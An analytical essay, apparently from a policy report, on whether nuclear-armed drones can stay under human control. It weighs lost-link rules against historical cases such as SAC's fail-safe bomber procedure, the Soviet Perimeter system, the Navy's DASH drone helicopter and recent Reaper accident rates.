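In this system authority stays with the President, and the crews supply the ability to launch. Other crews can stop a launch until the missile leaves the silo, and after that nobody can. A state could copy much of this for a drone by requiring votes from two ground stations and letting a third station block them. Silo missiles show that remote launch is compatible with positive human control, which seriously weakens any objection to nuclear-armed drones based only on their lack of a crew.

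### Fifty missiles out of contact

Silo crews have lost contact with their weapons too. On 23 October 2010, a communications failure at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming affected all 50 missiles in one squadron, one-ninth of the US land-based force. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a mechanical part had apparently failed. The electronic queries that control centres regularly send to check each missile's condition fell out of step with one another and jammed the system. The crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the fault.

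The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported officials' statements that the missiles could not have launched by accident and that backup systems could have fired them if necessary. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) cited early press reports that a power failure had cut communication with the missiles and affected some of their security protocols. But Colonel Todd Vician told the Associated Press (2010) that crews could still monitor the missiles' security throughout. Officials had an obvious interest in reassuring the public, and Cronk's *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (2010) reports the Air Force's assurance that the public was never in danger.

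The outage did not affect the President's authority or, by the official account, the ability to launch. It is less certain that an unauthorised launch could have been stopped, because a command to block one has to reach the missile, and the crews' main route to it had failed. The outage also shows how one faulty part can cut off many weapons at once. A fleet of drones that shared satellites or ground software could be cut off in the same way.

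Even on the more alarming account, the missiles stayed where they were. A drone flying at 600 km/h would cover 450 km in 45 minutes, and its software would have to navigate, manage its fuel and keep it out of foreign airspace without help. Unlike a missile in a silo, the drone would also have to return to base. Technicians can drive out to repair a silo's buried cable, which is also much harder for an enemy to jam than a radio signal.

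These differences answer Cartwright better than the absence of a crew does. People can leave a silo missile alone because it stays in place when they lose contact with it, and because they can get to it if something goes wrong. A drone's radio link carries the order to attack, as the link to a silo does, but it is also the only way people can correct the aircraft's course and check on its bombs.

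A drone does have some advantages over a silo. An enemy knows where a silo is and can target it, so its owners may feel pressure to launch before they lose the missile. They also cannot recall the missile after launch. A drone with a working link gives leaders more time to change their minds.

### How much can a remote operator judge?

Codes and votes are useful only if the people using them know what is happening. An operator monitors the drone through its cameras, navigation and weapon sensors, after its software has processed the readings. If the navigation is wrong, the operator's map may show the drone over open ocean when it is somewhere else. Hruby and Miller note that an attacker can alter a drone's path by sending it false GPS coordinates. The screen may still look normal, and the operator may approve the next step in good faith.

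Something similar happened with conventional weapons in 2003, when US Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Army investigators found that people had the final decision to fire in both cases, but trusted false signals from their automated radar. Patriot crews at the time had a culture of "trusting the system without question". A Patriot crew has very little time to decide, whereas a drone's operators would have hours during most of a patrol, so the case is most relevant to the minutes before a release or just after an alarm.

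Flight simulator experiments described in the same paper suggest that lack of time is not the only problem. People flying with very good but imperfect automated aids missed problems the aids had not pointed out. They also followed the aids when their own training suggested that the aircraft might be at risk. An operator who had watched hundreds of uneventful patrols would have good reason to believe the screen. Similarly, Horowitz and colleagues worry that warning software may perform well in peacetime and build up trust that nobody can test in a real nuclear crisis.

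Putting people aboard does not solve the problem, though they help most when they have something to check the instruments against. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 with a crew who had manual control but, according to Horowitz and colleagues, failed to understand how the automated systems would respond. Pilots aboard helped more in 2007, when a software fault struck eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line. The fighters lost navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications, but the pilots could still see their tanker aircraft and followed them back to Hawaii. The crew of Flight 447, over the ocean at night, had far less to look at.

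A remote human can overrule a machine, as Stanislav Petrov did in the best-known false alarm of the Cold War. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty far from any missile, received a satellite warning that five US missiles were on their way, which the system gave its highest level of confidence. He put the odds of a real attack at about even and correctly reported a malfunction. His case does not show how often other people would do the same, and the Patriot crews did not overrule their system.

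Horowitz and colleagues draw a practical lesson from the Soviet system's warning, which showed the words "launch" and "missile strike" although the sensors had only detected a flash. If the system had shown what it measured, Petrov would have had to interpret the reading, which takes longer, but he would have known how little evidence supported the warning. Similarly, instead of "weapons safe", a drone's display could show the position of each release lock, which sensor supplied the reading and how old the reading was.

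Governments have said little about this kind of detail. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found that human control had become more prominent in international discussions, but that national positions were still unclear. A state could promise to keep a "human in the loop" and meet the promise with an operator who presses a button whenever prompted. The promise is still useful because positive human control requires a human order, but the Patriot crews were in the loop too. It would be more useful if it specified what operators must be able to check without relying on the drone, and how much time they must have to refuse. Radar or another aircraft could confirm where the drone is, but operators would have to rely on the drone's own sensors to know whether its bombs are still locked.

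## What should the platform do when it loses contact?

A nuclear-armed drone that loses its radio link should normally keep its bombs locked and fly home. This rule prevents a broken radio from starting a war, but it also lets an enemy with a good enough jammer send the whole fleet back to base. Every rule that resists jamming allows the drone to attack when nobody can stop it.

### Six rules for a lost link

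Engineers first have to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. A long threshold lets the platform fly unsupervised for a long time, but a short one would abort patrols whenever the signal briefly faded. The engineers then choose among six main rules for what the platform does next.

| Rule | What it protects against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | An unordered attack | The patrol, which an enemy can end by jamming |
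| Keep circling for a set time | Aborting a patrol over a short outage | Fuel, and time without supervision |
| Disable the weapons | Use of the bombs by whoever finds them | The bombs, even if the link comes back a minute later |
| Ditch in the sea or self-destruct | A stray flight into foreign airspace, or capture of a working aircraft | The aircraft, with bombs or plutonium left at the site |
| Carry out an order already received | An enemy who jams the link to stop an ordered attack | Any chance of recall |
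| Attack if onboard sensors indicate war | An enemy who kills the leaders before they can give an order | The human decision to attack |

The first four rules are fail-safe, meaning that a failure or silence does not lead to an attack. The last is fail-deadly, because silence can lead to one. Carrying out an earlier order falls between the two, because people did decide to attack but can no longer call it off.

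A designer can combine the rules. A drone might circle for half an hour, then head for base, and ditch only if it cannot reach a runway. The permanent measures make sense only as a last resort, because otherwise a few minutes of jamming could disarm the fleet for good, whereas a drone that has flown home can go out again the next day.

### How bomber crews handled silence

The United States faced a version of this choice in the 1950s. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US nuclear bombers, feared that a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground. SAC planners aimed to keep a third of the aircraft loaded and ready for immediate take-off, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, SAC's successor. But radar warnings were unreliable, and commanders did not want to start a war over a false alarm.

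SAC planned to launch its bombers early and decide later whether they should attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written in 1958 for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calls this the "Fail Safe" concept. Before take-off, commanders told crews to turn back at a given point on the route unless they had received the "go" word. The chief of staff had already instructed SAC to launch its alert force automatically in a defence emergency.

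Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, an account from the period, describes the procedure from the crew's side:

1. When radar showed something that nobody could identify, SAC's commander ordered a war plan into operation. Crews took off towards their targets by way of a turning point that differed for each mission.
2. A crew that reached this point without a coded order to proceed had to turn round and go home.
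3. A crew that did receive an order checked it with base. It also cross-checked the message and the radio frequency in case the order was a decoy, and then waited for another order to confirm it.
4. A crew that went on could still be called home until it dropped its bomb.

In the Air Force's tests, 95% of the aircraft received the "go" word. In a real war, the other 5% would have turned back without it, though the chief of staff expected better radios to shrink that share. Accepting that loss meant a false alarm would not send any aircraft to a target. Missiles could not be recalled after launch, according to the U.S. Air Force memorandum.

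Launching bombers on a false alarm carried some risk, although the same memorandum claims it would not carry "the slightest risk". Bombers could crash, and Soviet radar operators could see them coming without knowing where they would turn. When Moscow complained about the flights, Time dismissed the complaint as propaganda. It reported that no bomber had ever reached its turning point in an emergency launch caused by an unidentified radar contact, and it quoted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, himself an Air Force general, as calling the system foolproof.

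Later in 1958 SAC tried something closer to a drone patrol. For three months, Operation "Head Start" kept nuclear-armed B-52s from a base in Maine in the air around the clock, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no answer. A different version of the message would "commit the crew to combat".

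Without the routine messages, a crew that heard nothing could not have known whether headquarters had no orders to give or the crew's receiver was broken. A drone would need similar signals for the same reason. But the sender of a one-way message cannot tell who has received it, so controllers might not know which drones had lost contact and were already on their way home.

### What a machine would do instead

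| What the bomber crew did | What a drone would need |
|---|---|
| Recognised the turning point | Navigation that still works if someone jams or falsifies GPS |
| Noticed that no order had come | A clock, and regular authenticated signals |
| Checked that an order was genuine | Cryptographic authentication |
| Checked the order with base | A working transmitter as well as a receiver |
| Listened for a recall | A receiver that stays on until release |
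| Turned round and flew home | Automatic return |

Software could do some of these jobs better than a crew, because a crew can get tired, misread a code, or convince itself that a missing order must have been sent. Automatic return is the hardest of these jobs to do dependably.

A crew could also doubt an order that had passed every formal check. If a valid code arrived an hour after an ordinary news broadcast from the city the enemy had supposedly destroyed, the crew might ask for confirmation. A drone would do so only if a programmer had foreseen the contradiction.

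The fail-safe procedure dealt with lost contact only before the turning point, when a crew that heard nothing flew home. Once a crew had confirmed its order and flown on, a recall had to reach it to bring it back, and Time's account describes no instruction to turn back if the radio went quiet. SAC therefore combined two of the six rules, returning home if contact was lost before an order and carrying out the order if contact was lost after it. A drone that copied the procedure would do the same, but with nobody aboard to reconsider after the order was confirmed.

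### Perimeter

The Soviet Union worried more about having nobody left to give the launch order than about launching too early. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons aboard. The country relied mainly on missiles in silos, and an enemy might have killed its leaders and cut its communications before anyone could launch the missiles.

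Perimeter was meant to get a launch order through after such an attack. It used command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and send the order directly to individual silos. The United States had a similar system, which a person had to decide to use, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*. The dispute about Perimeter is over whether it also required a person to decide.

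In Podvig's reconstruction, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. In a crisis, the leaders could send a "preliminary command" that made it possible to transmit one. The command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch itself, but only if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost. The reserve post could therefore treat silence from Moscow as evidence, but could not order a launch on that basis alone.

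Horowitz and colleagues describe sensors for light, radiation, ground shaking and air pressure. In the accounts they draw on, if the sensors detected a nuclear explosion, the system checked for contact with the General Staff and waited about 15 minutes to an hour. If no order to halt arrived, it passed the authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) also describe a transfer of authority to a lower-ranking official, and they call the system semiautonomous.

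Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about whether it could also work without human involvement. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes a December 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. He said a system called the Dead Hand was in place and would launch all remaining missiles automatically, without anyone pushing a button. He added it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

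Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the same interviewer that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Hines and colleagues record his conclusion that the trigger "was never realized". A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had explored such systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other interviewees thought the automatic trigger had been deployed for use in crises (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

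Memory alone cannot settle this, and the records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews come from notes, not recordings. Podvig cites better evidence from Soviet papers of the 1980s. They show that officials discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on in a dangerous period, after warning the adversary, but that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way.

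The existence of the command missiles is therefore well established, as is the need for leaders to enable the system in a crisis. A person probably had to take the last step, but Podvig says outsiders do not know how much freedom the operators of the reserve post would have had. Perimeter's present state is even less clear. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* in 2009, the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who had interviewed one of its developers, said it was still in place on lower alert. A later Interfax report, translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, included the claim that Russia had modernised it.

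There was a serious argument for building the Soviet system. Horowitz and colleagues report that former Soviet officers said its purpose was to calm their own leaders. A leader who trusts that retaliation will happen can wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. This purpose would also explain why Moscow kept the system secret, which made no sense if the aim was to frighten Washington.

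A drone that attacked on a sensor alarm would lack most of Perimeter's safeguards. Leaders could still enable the rule in advance, as Soviet leaders did with the preliminary command. Perimeter's sensors were on Soviet territory, where the explosions would occur, but a drone over the ocean might see little more than a distant flash. The drone would also have no officers in a bunker to take the final step to launch. The rule would amount to the automatic mode that, according to Podvig's evidence, Soviet leaders never used.

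### Why silence is so hard to interpret

A broken antenna, a solar storm, jamming and the destruction of the capital can all leave a drone's receiver silent. Unless the drone has another way to tell these causes apart, it will respond to all four in the same way.

If drones return to base whenever they lose contact, an enemy can end their patrol by jamming their communications, without shooting at them or breaking a code. Jamming kills nobody and can stop at any moment, so a government might try it in a crisis in which it would never risk shooting down a nuclear-armed aircraft. Drones that all turn back at once will also arrive together at a few known runways, where missiles can destroy them. The return rule is therefore weakest when the drones are meant for a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack.

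If a platform might launch when it loses contact, jamming it becomes dangerous for the jammer, which is part of the appeal of such a design. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating a nuclear threat can make it more believable, because a computer would carry it out even if doing so were irrational. They tested this on British members of parliament and the British public, using a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. All three experiments gave at least some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective, though they call that evidence somewhat inconsistent. They do not recommend such systems.

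The threat also works only if the enemy knows about the fail-deadly rule and believes it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state cannot easily prove what its software will do. If the enemy does not believe the rule, it will jam the drones anyway. Even a credible rule does not prevent accidental faults, because the enemy does not cause them.

### Comparing the rules with numbers

A calculation with assumed numbers illustrates how the rules compare. Suppose a state flies 1,000 peacetime patrols and 5% of them suffer a harmless outage, which makes 50 lost links. In four out of five cases, the link returns while the drone can still circle. The drone's war sensors give a false alarm in one of every 1,000 lost links and detect a real nuclear attack 80% of the time.

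Now suppose the same number of patrols during a war in which jamming cuts 90% of the links and lasts longer than the drones can keep circling. The leaders may not want a nuclear attack, or they may have suffered one and ordered retaliation after the jamming began. The table includes, as the extreme case, a rule that the drones attack on loss of contact alone.

| Rule | Peace, 50 links lost | Jamming, no attack wanted, 900 links lost | Jamming, retaliation ordered, 900 links lost |
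|---|---|---|---|
| Return home | 50 aborted patrols | 900 aborted patrols | 100 drones attack |
| Circle, then return | 10 aborted patrols | 900 aborted patrols | 100 drones attack |
| Attack on silence | 50 unordered attacks | 900 unordered attacks | 1,000 drones attack |
| Attack on a sensor alarm | 0.05 expected wrongful attacks | 0.9 expected wrongful attacks | 820 drones attack |

In peacetime, returning home is clearly the best choice. It wastes 50 flights, and circling first reduces that to ten. Returning home is the worst choice in the last column, where nine-tenths of the force goes home when the leaders want it to attack. Attacking on silence is the worst choice in peacetime and the best in the last column. No rule does well in every column because the drone cannot determine which column applies.

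The sensor rule is a worse compromise than its figure of 0.05 expected wrongful attacks per 1,000 patrols suggests. A state that kept ten drones in the air on three-day patrols would fly 1,000 patrols in 300 days, so it should expect one wrongful nuclear attack about every 16 years. Under wartime jamming, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in 1,000 patrols rises to about 59%, assuming the sensors work as well in war as in peace. If explosions and electronic interference raised the false-alarm rate to one in 100, the expected number of wrongful attacks in 1,000 patrols would be nine.

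These figures also rest on the assumption that each false alarm is independent. If all the drones ran the same faulty software, the average could still be 0.05, but with a one-in-1,000 chance that all 50 would attack. The 2010 outage that cut off a whole squadron of US missiles shows that faults can be shared.

Even a good sensor can give many false alarms when the event it detects is very rare. Suppose that a real nuclear attack cuts the link on one patrol in 10,000. In peacetime, only about one in 500 losses of contact would then be caused by an attack. If the sensors never missed a real attack, an alarm during a loss of contact would raise the probability of an attack to about two-thirds, so one such alarm in three would still be false. If real attacks were ten times rarer, five in six would be false.

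The US limit on mistaken prearming signals is one in a million per aircraft lifetime. A drone that lost its link on five of its 100 patrols could meet that limit only if its sensors gave a false alarm less than once in five million lost links. Nobody could demonstrate such a rate, because although engineers know from tests what a nuclear explosion looks like, they don't know how often a drone's sensors would mistake something else for one during a war.

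### Partial remedies

A drone with several independent links would lose contact less often. It might carry one radio for satellites, one for long-range signals from the ground and one for nearby aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues suggest using long-endurance uninhabited aircraft as relays in case satellites fail. If each of three links failed independently on 5% of patrols, all three would fail together on only one patrol in 8,000, which would nearly solve the problem of lost contact in peacetime.

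Extra links help much less against jamming. If an enemy could cut each link 90% of the time, having three links instead of one would raise the number of drones still in contact from 100 to 271 out of 1,000, but the other 729 would lose all three. The number in contact would probably be even lower, because an enemy that can jam one link will prepare for the others. Each extra receiver also gives a hacker another way in.

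Time limits can keep a drone from carrying out an outdated order. An attack order might be valid for five hours, after which the drone's weapons relock and it turns for home. This prevents a drone that lost contact before a ceasefire from attacking two days later. But if the target is four hours away, leaders may still be unable to stop the attack for four hours. They could shorten the limit to one hour and renew it by radio, but then an enemy could cancel the attack by jamming the radio for an hour. Leaders can choose how long they risk being unable to stop an attack, but a limit that withstands jamming must cover the whole flight to the target.

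Separate codes for recall and release help guard against forged messages. If one code did both, anyone who stole it to recall the drones could also use it to attack. Separate codes also allow different safeguards, so that one officer could recall a drone but release would require several. Making recall too easy is also dangerous, because an enemy who obtained that code could send the fleet home with less effort than jamming would take. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2015) says that access to the codes is tightly controlled to keep unauthorised people from obtaining the means to order or terminate nuclear use. Recall also fails if the drone cannot receive the code.

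Locking the weapons by default does the most good, because the unlock code has to come from outside and a drone that has lost contact cannot receive it. This works with every rule that brings the drone home, but not with a rule that lets it attack on a sensor alarm. Under that rule, the drone would have to carry everything needed to unlock and prearm its bombs, and anyone who captured the drone would have all of that too.

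A state could try to avoid this by keeping the code on the ground in peacetime and sending it only in a crisis, with an expiry time, much as the Soviet preliminary command enabled launch orders in advance. The drones would then be fail-safe on ordinary patrols but fail-deadly during the crisis, when jamming is most likely and the enemy is most likely to misread a stray aircraft. If the leaders changed their minds, they would have to reach every drone by radio to revoke the authority, or wait for it to expire.

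## How reliably do uninhabited platforms come home?

Large military drones usually come home, but a state that flew them constantly would have to plan on losing some. The US Air Force's drones have had roughly two to four serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, a state that kept ten nuclear-armed drones on patrol all year could expect to lose about one a year, along with its bombs. That accident rate comes mostly from flights that people steered over a working link, so it is weak evidence of how often a drone would return on its own.

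### Seven steps to a runway

A drone must complete seven steps to follow the rule "return home if contact is lost", and each step depends on an assumption about the drone or its surroundings.

1. Detect the lost link. The onboard computer expects regular, valid signals from the controllers and reacts when they stop. This assumes that it can tell a genuine signal from a forged one. It also misses failures in the other direction. If only the drone's transmitter has died, the drone still receives its signals and carries on with the patrol, while its controllers can no longer see where it is.
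2. Wait out a timer, in case the outage is brief, as when a turning aircraft's own wing blocks its antenna. Waiting assumes that the present course will stay safe until the timer runs out. A drone flying at 600 km/h covers 20 km in two minutes.
3. Choose a stored route. Controllers load a route home before take-off and should update it as the patrol moves. The drone assumes that the latest route suits its present position. A route that is safe from one end of a patrol area may cross a mountain or a foreign border from the other end.
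4. Navigate without outside signals. If GPS fails, the drone can use inertial navigation, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers track every movement since the last known position. Small errors build up. An error that grows by 1.5 km an hour, which is typical of a good aircraft system, reaches 7.5 km after five hours. That is accurate enough to find a coast but not a runway. The method also assumes that the drone has noticed the problem, which is harder if an enemy sends false GPS signals instead of blocking the real ones.
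5. Avoid traffic and weather. Controllers normally do this by talking to air traffic control and checking forecasts. A drone on its own needs sensors that can detect other aircraft, or a route that everyone else has been told to keep clear. It also needs enough fuel for headwinds that nobody forecast.
6. Land. The drone has to line up with the runway to within a few metres, usually with the help of precise satellite signals or equipment on the ground. This assumes that the equipment works and that the runway is clear and undamaged. Some drones rely on a crew at the airfield to land them over a short-range radio link, and can only circle nearby until that crew takes over.
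7. Regain control. If the link comes back, the controllers have to prove who they are, find out what the drone is doing and match their own settings to it before they take over. Otherwise the handover itself can send the drone a sudden wrong command.

If each of the seven steps works 999 times in 1,000 and failures are independent, the whole procedure works 99.3% of the time. Ten drones flying three-day patrols all year would make about 1,217 flights. If 5% of them lost their link, as in the earlier comparison of lost-link rules, there would be about 61 automatic returns a year, and one would go wrong roughly every two years and four months. Some of those failures would be harmless, such as a landing at the wrong airfield, but others would end in a crash or a flight into foreign airspace.

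### The Navy's drone helicopter

The closest precedent for a nuclear-armed drone is the QH-50 DASH (Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter), which the US Navy operated from late 1962 until the winter of 1970–71. The Navy wanted to attack distant submarines from old destroyers whose decks were too small for an ordinary helicopter. DASH could carry two homing torpedoes, and its designers also planned for it to carry a nuclear depth charge.

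An officer on deck flew the drone's take-off. A second officer, in the ship's combat information centre, then set his dials to the drone's speed, heading and height and took over. He steered it by radar to where sonar had placed the submarine, pressed the arming and release switches, and steered it back for the deck officer to land. The drone carried no sensors to find a target and could fly for just over two hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weird Nukes of Yesteryear* (2010), adapted by Norman Polmar and Robert Norris from their history of the US nuclear arsenal.

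Almost everything therefore depended on the radio link. *The DASH WEAPON SYSTEM*, a history from the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation, which preserves the manufacturer's records, explains that the ship turned each command into audio tones and sent them to the drone. A decoder there turned the tones back into control movements or into the on-off signals that armed and released a torpedo. Neither the ship nor the drone had backups, so the failure of a single component in the command system meant the loss of the aircraft. The history mentions no automatic return and no check on who had sent a command. The US Air Force's present software criteria would require such a check.

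By June 1970 the Navy had lost 411 of the 746 drones built for it. The Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation gives this breakdown of the causes, which it attributes to the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress:

| Cause of loss | Share |
|---|---|
| Failure of electronics on the ship or the drone | 80% |
| Controller error | 10% |
| Enemy action over Vietnam | 5% |
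| Failure of the airframe or engine | 5% |

The original audit is GAO's *Adverse Effects Of Producing Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopters Before Completion Of Development* (31 December 1970). Its title attributes the problems to early production, and its catalogue entry shows that Congress requested the review but lists no causes of loss. The percentages therefore depend on the Foundation's account. They also favour the manufacturer, because Gyrodyne built the airframe and the government supplied the electronics. But Roger Connor, a curator at the US National Air and Space Museum, also blamed electronic malfunctions and operator error in comments to Smithsonian magazine, so the Foundation's broad account is probably right.

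*Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH*, an entry in an online directory of US military missiles, explains that the Navy had to rush the drone's tests because shipyards were converting the destroyers faster than planned. The Navy delivered aircraft with unsolved faults in their automatic stabilisation, and 27 crashed in the first two months of service. In June 1963 the Navy grounded the drones for several weeks because vibration was disrupting their altitude sensors.

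### Why the losses continued

"Electronic failure" covers several different problems. One was that the drone sent nothing back, so its controller could not tell which way it was pointing. It also showed up poorly on the ship's radar. When the Navy later fitted some of the drones with television cameras to spot gunfire off Vietnam, the pictures showed that a drone could be obeying every command while its controller had no idea where it was, so the Navy could lose an aircraft even when the link was working.

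Controllers' inexperience also contributed. Destroyers sailing with aircraft carriers did not fly their drones on the way to a deployment, to save them, and could not fly them in forward areas because of electronic interference. As a result, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, controllers got very little practice over a typical six months at sea. The Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *How The Navy Failed DASH* reproduces a September 1970 memo in which Lieutenant Commander Ira Anderson made similar complaints. Controllers had attended lectures on emergencies, but the Navy had no simulator for practising them. They typically spent two years in the job and then left it for good.

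Operators of a nuclear-armed drone would face the same conflict between practice and risk. They would need to fly often to stay ready, but each flight with real weapons would expose those weapons to accidents. Simulators and unarmed flights, both of which the Navy could have had, would solve much of this.

Japan's experience suggests how much organisation mattered. Its navy borrowed three of the drones and bought 17 more. By early 1970 it was losing one for about every 500 flight hours, and by the time it retired the type in 1977 it had reported only three losses. One of its drones made 2,660 landings. The Foundation suggests that short deployments helped. By contrast, the US fleet lost one per 80 flight hours in 1968, according to Naval Gazing's *DASH* (2026), a naval history blog article that gives no source for the figure. As a rough check, Anderson's memo passes on a rumour that the drones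 had exceeded the 25-hour life their designers expected by some 400%, which implies a life of about 125 hours.

A short life for the drone had once seemed acceptable because the alternative weapon was a rocket whose booster cost about $5,000. Naval Gazing calculates that a $100,000 drone would therefore pay for itself after 20 attacks. The calculation left out peacetime training, in which drones were lost without sinking any submarines. A nuclear patrol would consist almost entirely of uneventful flights, so its owners could not justify losses in this way even if the aircraft were cheap.

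### Did DASH ever carry a nuclear weapon?

Sources disagree about which nuclear weapon the Navy intended for DASH. Polmar and Norris name the B57, a depth bomb with a yield of about 5 kilotons, and Smithsonian magazine's *D.A.S.H. Goes to War* also names the Mk 57. The Foundation names the Mark 17 depth charge, with the W44 warhead that the Navy also used on its anti-submarine rocket. *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH* also names the Mark 17 and gives its yield as 10 kilotons. It says only the later QH-50D model had this option, while Naval Gazing says both models did. The Navy may have considered both weapons at different times.

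There is no public evidence that DASH ever flew with a live nuclear weapon or received nuclear certification. Polmar and Norris write that no ships are known to have carried the nuclear charges planned for it. DASH is therefore a precedent only for planning to put a nuclear weapon on a recoverable drone. Its losses are those of a conventional system, and nobody knows whether it would have passed a nuclear safety review.

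### Accident rates today

The US military counts an accident as Class A if it kills or permanently and totally disables someone, destroys an aircraft, or costs at least $2.5 million. In fiscal year 2011, when the cost threshold was lower, the Air Force's large drones had 13 Class A accidents, or 3.8 per 100,000 flight hours. An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was lower than the rate for the F-16, a crewed fighter.

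More recent figures are less complete. The Air Force stopped updating its public accident data for the MQ-9 Reaper, its main armed drone, after 2021. In the seven years to 2021, Reapers had an average of 7.2 Class A accidents a year, and nearly 4.6 were destroyed each year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Mishap* (2025). Across all its drones, the Air Force counted nine Class A accidents in 2023 and three in 2025 up to 5 August. These counts don't account for flight hours, so a fall could mean safer drones or less flying.

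The drones had thirteen accidents in 2011, a rate of 3.8 per 100,000 hours, so they flew about 342,000 hours that year. If the Reaper fleet later flew about that much per year, it had roughly 2.1 Class A accidents and 1.3 aircraft losses per 100,000 hours. If it flew only half as much, both rates double.

For comparison, the crewed B-52 bomber has had a little over one Class A accident per 100,000 hours across its whole service life. The B-2 fleet, at about 20 aircraft, is too small to give a steady rate. It had no crashes until 2008, when moisture in one aircraft's air sensors gave the flight computers false readings and it crashed on take-off at Guam. The two pilots could not save the aircraft and ejected. On accidents alone, the Reaper's record is somewhat worse than the B-52's but far better than DASH's.

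On 16 December 2024, a Reaper was flying over the Mediterranean when the part that joined its propeller to its engine failed. Its crew, on the ground, spent 16 minutes working through checklists to try to restore thrust, then shut down the engine and brought the aircraft down in the sea. The control link lasted until shortly before the aircraft hit the water, so the crew would have had time to disable any bombs aboard by remote command. The Air Force never recovered the wreckage and could not establish why the part had failed.

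### Two drones that did not turn back

An uninhabited aircraft can also keep flying after its operators lose control of it. In September 2009 an armed Reaper did so over Afghanistan, heading towards the border. The US Air Force sent a crewed fighter to shoot it down before it could leave Afghan airspace, and the wreck fell in a remote part of northern Afghanistan.

This worked because a fighter was close enough, the drone was over friendly territory and its owners were willing to destroy it. A nuclear patrol over the open ocean might have no fighter within reach. Even with a fighter nearby, the commander would have to choose between letting a nuclear-armed aircraft fly on and shooting it down, which would scatter the wreckage of its bombs.

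In August 2010 a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, a drone helicopter, lost its link during a test flight from a base in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return-home procedure, and it flew on for about 37 km towards Washington, DC, entering the restricted airspace around the capital. The operators regained control after about half an hour and landed it safely.

Designers can learn more from the Fire Scout incident than from the other one. The aircraft was otherwise sound, nobody was jamming it and the operators eventually got it back. It failed at the third step, choosing and following the stored route, and the fault was discovered only because the link had failed. Emergency software may go unused for hundreds of flights, so an aircraft can have an excellent safety record and still have a fault like this. Nobody was hurt, and the accident figures above would not include such a flight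 unless it caused expensive damage.

### Flying home through jamming

Most of the accident record comes from flights in which nobody was seriously trying to cut the link. Jamming may break the link, corrupt the navigation and interfere with the landing aids all at once.

In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in southern Estonia. Estonian officials thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone meant for a target in Russia, and that Russian interference with its navigation had sent it off course. In September about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland, where Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Belarus's military said jamming had made drones lose their way, while the Polish government treated the incursion as deliberate.

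These were mostly cheap one-way drones with simpler navigation than any nuclear platform would have, so they can't be used to estimate how often such a platform would fail. They are better evidence of how governments respond when a drone strays. A drone crossed a border, one government blamed jamming, another saw an attack, and fighters opened fire before anyone could establish which was right. A stray nuclear-armed drone could meet the same response.

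Large, more capable drones can still be useful in contested skies, as the war over Iran shows, but their owners accept losses that the owner of a nuclear-armed drone could not. In 2026, US Reapers appeared to film American strikes on Iranian aircraft and missile launchers, Task & Purpose reported. According to the same report, commanders turn to Reapers partly because losing one is safer and cheaper than losing a crewed aircraft, and militias in the Middle East have shot down several.

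In Ukraine, both sides have avoided radio jamming by steering small drones through a thin glass fibre that unwinds behind them, but the fibre's length limits the drones' range to tens of kilometres at most. An ocean patrol would need radio or have to operate without a link. It could navigate without GPS by combining inertial sensors with star sightings or radar images of a coastline. Iran's capture of a US RQ-170 drone in 2011 shows that the owner may not learn for certain which step an enemy attacked.

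If jamming reduced the reliability of two of the seven steps, navigating and landing, to 95% each, the whole procedure would work about 90% of the time. If the jamming cut off all ten drones at once, the state should expect one of them to fail to get home, and the chance of at least one failure would be about 66%. The state could lose as many aircraft in a single night of jamming as in a year of ordinary accidents.

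### Ten aircraft, all year

For any fleet, the estimated number of ordinary accidents in a year is the hours flown multiplied by the accident rate per hour. Ten platforms kept in the air all year fly 10 × 24 × 365 = 87,600 hours.

| Rate used | Per 100,000 hours | Expected in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Losses, at an assumed round figure | 1 | 0.9 |
| Class A accidents, B-52, whole service life | A little over 1 | About 1 |
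| Reapers destroyed, 2015–2021, estimated hours | 1.3 | 1.2 |
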